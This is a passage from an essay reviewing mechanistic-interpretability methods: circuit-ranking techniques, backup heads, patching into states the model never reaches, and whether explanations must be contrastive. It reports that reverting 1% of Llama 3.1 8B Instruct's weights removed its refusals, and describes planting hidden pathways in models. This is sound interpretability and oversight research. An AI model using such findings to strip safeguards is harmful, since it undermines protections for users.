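They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: the store task, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words, and tracking which object is in which box. The table averages the summary scores over the fifteen model–task pairs.

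| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each pair | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| A gradient estimate of noising | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The first row overstates the method's performance, because the researchers chose its settings using the same scores that the table reports. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does about as well on average as testing heads one at a time. Its main advantages are that it runs faster on the largest model and does better in the worst case.

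### Do witnesses help?

The three settings in the second row pin no witnesses. The researchers estimated the effect of pinning by fitting a statistical model to all their training runs. The table shows the estimated change from pinning every eligible component, divided by the uncertainty of the estimate. The figures therefore show the direction of each change and how clear it is, but not its size in points.

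| Model | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.8 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Pinning everything made all three scores worse on GPT-2 and Llama, though not by a clear margin, and on Qwen3 it improved only the net score. The best net score on each of Qwen3's five tasks came from a run with witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but they did not investigate this.

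These results count against using witnesses to find a circuit whose removal disables a behaviour. They are much weaker evidence on whether witnesses find actual causes, because kill and faithfulness are both measured with all the unpatched components free to respond. Head A in the invented network is an actual cause of "Mary", but patching it alone would give a kill of zero, so a ranking that correctly put A first would score worse.

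Pinning every downstream component also hides heads that act through others, such as the S-inhibition heads, just as measuring only direct effects does. The best witness for one head may therefore be a bad one for another. The reversed ranking of name movers and backups is still the main evidence that witnesses improve causal claims about real heads, and it comes from one task in one small model.

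### Keeping a circuit and removing it

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of components in the opposite way. At each step they choose a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked components and patch the rest, then adjust the ranking so that the model does better at keeping its original answer. During training they blend original and patched activations, so that components can be partly kept. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like a set of matryoshka dolls.

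Arora and colleagues' method leads the circuit ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Circuits that exactly reproduced the model's margin at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means the circuits' margins were often much larger than the model's own. This can happen if a circuit leaves out heads that push the model away from the right answer. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the measure, partly because it has no upper limit and partly because a random ranking scores about 0.25 just because its largest circuit includes every component.

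Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on the benchmark's twelve model-task pairs, using a measure that penalises any departure from the original margin. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of 12 and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. On their own fifteen pairs, JuntaLearner with one setting per model had a higher kill in twelve and a higher net in thirteen, but Matryoshka attribution had higher faithfulness in eight. This is unsurprising, because JuntaLearner learns what to remove, while Matryoshka attribution learns what to keep.

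Arora and colleagues also applied their method to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that returning 1% of them to their values before fine-tuning was enough to stop the model refusing requests. This addresses Miller's question about two situations, which here are the model before and after fine-tuning.

Redundancy is one reason the circuit that best preserves a behavior when kept may not be the one whose removal most disrupts it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* analyzes this difference by treating a circuit as a combination of the AND and OR gates described earlier and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs' contributions.

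| Gate | Inputs needed to preserve its effect | Inputs to remove to disable it | Test that finds all its inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one | Noising |
| OR | Any one | All | Denoising |
| ADDER | All | All | Either |

For example, suppose a circuit computes

output = (A₁ ∧ A₂) + (A₃ ∨ A₄)

Preserving the output requires A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. Disabling it requires removing A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore leave out A₃ or A₄.

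The proposed remedy is to search by both noising and denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to return about the same number of connections, or the method will misclassify some. In the store circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, as expected of backups, while those to an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles.

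Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits found by noising alone, but the combined circuits were no more faithful. The number of gates of each kind also varied with the search method, so the counts don't depend on the model alone. The combined search would still miss a perfect backup like B, because OR gates represent overdetermination and not preemption.

### States the model never reaches

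Pinning B at 0 while setting A to 0 puts the invented network in a state that no prompt produces. Patching can create such states in real models too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why with a geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produced abnormal activations in practice.

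An abnormal state is harmless if later layers ignore whatever is abnormal about it. It can be misleading if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer has three units. On normal prompts, the first two are both 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", and the third is always 0. The logit difference is

logit difference = first unit + 3 × third unit

The model never uses the second unit, and the third never changes. Suppose a researcher looking for a direction that controls the answer settles on the sum of the second and third units. This sum is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". Moving a "Mary" run along that direction until the sum is −1 changes the units from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The logit difference falls from 1 to −2 and the model outputs "John", as the researcher predicted. But the first unit, which normally determines the answer, hasn't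 changed.

Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can succeed through a dormant pathway of this kind, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied the problem in a setting where the right answer is known. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, but some interventions could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find out which interventions had relied on them.

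They found that interventions trained to produce a particular answer tended to work through these pathways. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns which direction to patch. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways, except where the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. Checking whether the patched activation looked unusual didn't help, because patches that succeeded through a planted pathway on that task were usually closer to normal activations than those that succeeded legitimately.

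A check on later layers by Liu and Chen worked better. They limited every later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. The check was good at identifying patches that relied on neurons outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the same check caught no more than 2.6% of the planted cases where only the combination of neuron values was abnormal. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers trained a direction on verb agreement while excluding the most obvious directions. About 30% of that direction's successes relied on out-of-range neurons.

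These experiments patched one position in the residual stream, so they don't directly test witnesses. A pinned component keeps a value it had in the run being explained, which is less artificial than multiplying an activation by 15, as some experiments do. But any abnormality is then in the combination of values, which is the kind Liu and Chen found hardest to detect.

JuntaLearner is less able to exploit dormant pathways than distributed alignment search, because it only chooses which whole heads to patch with activations from real prompts and can't learn new directions. But it selects sets of heads for their large effects, so it could still exploit such pathways.

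As Grant and colleagues emphasise, the harm also depends on the claim being made. Pinning B shows that A supplied three points to "Mary" in the actual run. It doesn't show what the network would do if A failed. To find that out, we should let B respond. Conditional co-ablation deliberately activates dormant components, which is appropriate because its claims are about how the model behaves after a component is removed.

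For some heads, we can also compare the result with the undisturbed run, where the name movers contribute 2.52 directly to the logit difference and the backups contribute 0.57. Ranking the two groups by witnesses gives the same order, so a dormant pathway probably doesn't explain that ranking. Heads that act through other heads have no comparable direct contribution to check, so claims about them depend more on the artificial states.

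## Whether explaining a mechanism means answering either question

The published account of the store circuit mainly describes what the name mover heads do across thousands of sentences, much as a physiology textbook describes how hearts pump blood without discussing a particular heartbeat. A circuit researcher could therefore object that both standards judge explanations by questions about particular outcomes, when the goal is to learn how the model finds the indirect object in general.

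The objection correctly describes what many researchers want. But it would defeat the two standards only if researchers could also test a general claim without specifying a contrast or dealing with backups.

### From single runs to averages

Philosophers often call general causal claims "type" claims and claims about actual causation "token" claims (*The Metaphysics of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to *From Type to Token* (2026), we check type claims by looking for regularities across a population, and token claims by asking what would have happened to a particular event under different conditions.

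A patching study usually tests particular events and then makes a claim about a population. Suppose a researcher noises a head on many pairs of prompts and averages the effects. Each effect compares one run with the same run after a single change, but the average describes the whole set of prompts and may not match the effect on any single run. In the next table, "Mary" leads "John" by two points on every prompt, and noising any one of three invented heads lowers that lead by an average of one point.

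| Head | Effect of noising on the lead | Average fall | Prompts where "John" then leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Falls by 1 on every prompt | 1 | 0% |
| Second | Falls by 4 on a quarter of prompts, otherwise unchanged | 1 | 25% |
| Third | Falls by 3 on half the prompts and rises by 1 on the rest | 1 | 50% |

The first head is never a but-for cause of "Mary" outscoring "John". The third is a but-for cause on half the prompts and works against "Mary" on the other half. If a researcher reports only the average, readers can't tell these heads apart.

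An average effect doesn't describe a mechanism either. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works. So a researcher who wants a mechanism needs more than an average, even if they aren't interested in any single output.

### What one patched run can show

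Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to match claims with evidence. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. **Association.** Do certain activations tend to accompany refusals?
2. **Intervention.** Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
3. **Counterfactual.** On this prompt, where the model complied, what change to its activations would have made it refuse?

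They argue that evidence from one rung can't support a claim on a higher one, and they place activation patching on the second rung. In another example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if layer 5 had been in the state it has for "The Colosseum is in". To answer this, they say, we must infer the hidden factors behind the original run, change layer 5, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. In their view, patching does only the second step.

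This seems too strict for claims about activations. The prompt and weights determine every activation, so there are no hidden factors to infer, and rerunning the network from layer 5 gives the result. If the model samples its output, we can reuse the same random number. So a patch on one prompt shows what the network would have done in that run. Joshi and colleagues are right that this answer doesn't carry over to other prompts and that we have to specify what we hold fixed, which is the problem of choosing a witness. Their caution also applies to claims about concepts such as honesty, because we can't tell from the network's equations which activations, if any, correspond to them.

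Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Of 185 claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, or 47% if we excuse those whose only fault was conventional wording. Language models did most of the annotation, and their agreement about the strength of claims was only moderate. The scheme also treated "encodes" and "the circuit" as signs of a counterfactual claim. But "the circuit" suggests that no other circuit performs the task, which is a general claim, and they say elsewhere that uniqueness doesn't depend on a claim's rung. The study is evidence that researchers often word their claims too strongly, but it doesn't show that they are really making claims about single runs.

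### Explaining why by explaining how

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the objection a philosophical basis. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the form of computations over the representations it has learned, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. What needs explaining is how the network generalises from its training data to new inputs. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

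- **Model-level.** They concern the neural network and not the software around it.
- **Ontic.** They refer to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** They trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show them to be wrong.

On this view, we explain why something happens by explaining how it happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes match the network's activations at each layer across a chosen set of inputs. This definition is stricter than the faithfulness scores used to rank circuits, which compare only outputs. It doesn't refer to a foil or any particular run.

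Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, likewise ask for an account of a network's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. They accept that existing methods can explain particular outputs, but think no collection of such explanations is enough to understand the whole system.

Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found neurons that respond to curves and traced their inputs back through the earlier layers. Simple edge detectors feed into line detectors and detectors of rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe its algorithm. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and it responded to images much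 as the original did. This is strong evidence for a mechanism, and it doesn't depend on explaining the classification of any particular image.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are less committed to one kind of explanation. They argue that researchers often rely on unstated assumptions about what makes an explanation good. For example, sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations into more or fewer features depending on the settings a researcher chooses. This is a serious problem if there is one true way to divide up the network, which Williams and colleagues doubt. They think different divisions may suit different goals, such as controlling outputs, understanding generalisation or detecting deception. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether mechanistic explanations are unique, also recommends stating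 the practical goals of such explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on what someone wants to do with it. This partly concedes van Fraassen's view that the context of a question determines which answers are relevant. The network's computations may not depend on anyone's interests, but a useful description has to leave out most of those computations.

### A range of changes

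James Woodward's interventionism, another account of causal explanation, applies to both single events and regularities. In the version in *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, explaining why a variable E had the value e requires a generalisation E = f(C) and the actual value of C, which together imply that E = e. We must also be able to use the generalisation to work out how E would have differed if C had taken other values.

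Hooke's law, F = −kX, for example, explains the force a spring exerts when stretched by two centimetres, and it also gives the force at three. If we stretch the spring too far, it breaks and the law no longer holds. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant over the range of changes for which it continues to hold. The Halpern–Pearl definition requires only one alternative value that makes a difference, whereas Woodward's account favours generalisations that hold over a wide range of changes.

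The objection is most convincing here. We can use the equations of the invented network with heads A, B and G to work out what would happen under any change to the heads. The equations include B's role as a backup for A, so we don't need to decide whether A caused "Mary" on a given run or name a foil. Someone who understood all the equations would have a good general explanation of the network.

The equations of a real language model are too numerous for anyone to understand in this way, so researchers look for a simpler causal model. They can test whether it matches the network using causal abstraction, a framework developed by Geiger and colleagues. In an interchange intervention, researchers patch activations from one prompt into a run on another, make the corresponding replacement in the simpler model, and check whether the two outputs agree. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional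 Fidelity*, describes accuracy, the share of interventions on which the outputs agree, as a graded measure of faithfulness. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the simpler model is an exact abstraction of the network if accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower.

Even an exact abstraction can leave out a cause. Suppose our simpler model of the invented network has one internal variable, which corresponds to G:

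if G is active, output "Mary"; otherwise output "the"

This model's accuracy is 100% because swapping G's activation between any two prompts always gives the output it predicts. It omits A and B because one of them is always active, so "Mary" always gets its three points. The model is a good explanation of when the network outputs a name rather than "the", but it doesn't explain why that name is never "John".

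In a second interchange intervention, we take a prompt where A is inactive and G is active, and replace B's activation with its inactive value from a prompt where A is active. Neither A nor B then supplies the three points, so "John" wins. The simpler model needs variables for A and B to predict this. Choosing which variables to include is therefore another form of choosing the foil.

### Contrasts between regularities

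Kästner and Crook rely on such a contrast themselves when they discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label, but Kästner and Crook object that this wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on labels rather than objects. That question is about how CLIP behaves in general, but it still has a fact (CLIP relied on labels) and a foil (it relied on objects). Researchers explained the reliance on labels by finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

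Testing the curve detectors also required a contrast, because the neurons might have responded to a limited set of curved objects rather than to curves in general. Olah's team used artificial images to tell these possibilities apart, and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour and whether or not the shapes were filled in. Without such an alternative, it would be hard to say what evidence could count against calling them curve detectors.

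These cases suggest that we need a contrast to test a claim about a component's role, because many components contribute to a behaviour without doing the job the claim assigns to them. The cases don't settle whether all explanation is contrastive. We can follow the account of how lines combine into curves without having a foil in mind.

### A head that passed three tests out of four

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head when it passes three tests: removing it damages a behaviour, its activation contains information about the task, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026) added a fourth test in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum.

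The study used Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Qwen had to add or subtract clock times, removing the five most important attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The same removal lowered the log-probability by at most 0.486 on any other type of task. Restoring the original activation of the most important head, head 0.0, while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage.

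Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control test where the activation came from a prompt asking for the same computation as the target. The patch had moved something general about the prompt and nothing specific to addition.

Heads in the other models also failed the transfer test:

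| Model | Task | Head | Share of damage repaired | Change in log-probability of the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama | Properties of digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama | Comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral | Dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

The first three tests show that a head matters, but none of them checks whether it selects addition rather than subtraction. Like the oxygen in Lipton's example of the fire, head 0.0 may help cause the right answer on many prompts without explaining why the model added on some and subtracted on others. A claim about what caused one answer could then be true even though the claim about the head's general role is false.

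However, the failed transfers don't prove that the heads lack these roles. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In a separate check, adding a direction known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The subtraction prompt is also explicit, and other heads may carry its instruction too, so changing one head might not be enough.

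### Redundancy in a general mechanism

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found redundancy of this kind in models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. A simple classifier could identify the task from the model's activations with 100% accuracy. But patching in another task's activations at any single position never made the model switch tasks, and adding noise at any single example position never disrupted its answers. The researchers had to patch nearly all the positions together to transfer a task.

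Redundancy may be a bigger problem for general claims than for claims about single runs. An explanation of one output can leave out an inactive backup like B, except as a witness, but a complete account of the mechanism must include it.

Comparing activations won't necessarily reveal this. Suppose we study the invented network only on prompts where A is active. An explanation that describes B as always inactive matches the network perfectly at every step, and so does one that describes B as a backup for A. Both are fully faithful on those prompts by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure. To tell them apart, we have to deactivate A or find prompts where it is inactive.

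### Choosing a standard for a purpose

Suppose a model has helped someone with a dangerous request, and investigators want to know why it complied rather than refused. They need both standards because they are asking about one run and have a clear foil. Joshi and colleagues' counterfactual question is a good place to start, but finding a change that would have made the model refuse may not reveal what went wrong, since a strong enough push towards refusal might make it refuse almost anything. The investigators should look for a cause that was present in this run and absent when the model refused a similar request, then test it with possible backup causes held fixed. Average effects can suggest candidates but can't establish which mattered in this run.

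The cause may also lie outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a model-level explanation accounts for the probabilities a network assigns to next tokens. But people use systems that also sample tokens, call tools and sometimes combine several models. Someone who examined only activations could miss a faulty tool or an unlikely sample.

Someone who contests a loan decision might want to know how to succeed next time, in which case they need a contrastive answer whose foil is approval and which cites something they can change. Kästner and Crook think methods that find such changes are already useful for this. If the person instead wants to show that the bank discriminated against them, they need to know what actually caused the rejection, which the but-for test missed in Alice's case. A general finding that the bank's network penalises women would support her complaint, but neither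 that finding nor an average effect of zero would prove whether her gender affected this decision.

The objection is most persuasive when a model is being certified for future use, because nobody yet knows which outputs will need explaining. Kästner and Crook cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations. They imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness as CLIP. Explanations of its past decisions might never mention written labels if no one had yet put one on a bag. Knowing that some of its neurons respond to both objects and words would give inspectors a reason to test it with labelled bags.

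A certifier therefore needs a general account that holds over a wide range of inputs, including unusual ones. Joshi and colleagues describe this as transportability, the question of when a causal finding from one setting remains valid in another. Average effects on familiar prompts are weak evidence of transportability, especially if the failures that matter most are rare. If a developer claims to have removed a dangerous capability by disabling a circuit, the certifier should also ask what happens when dormant backups or other components respond, including on prompts the developer didn't use to find the circuit.

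Current methods are far from providing such an account for a large language model. The curve circuit shows that a detailed mechanistic explanation is possible, but it covers one function in the early layers of an image classifier. For now, a certifier would have to combine partial accounts of mechanisms with extensive behavioural testing.
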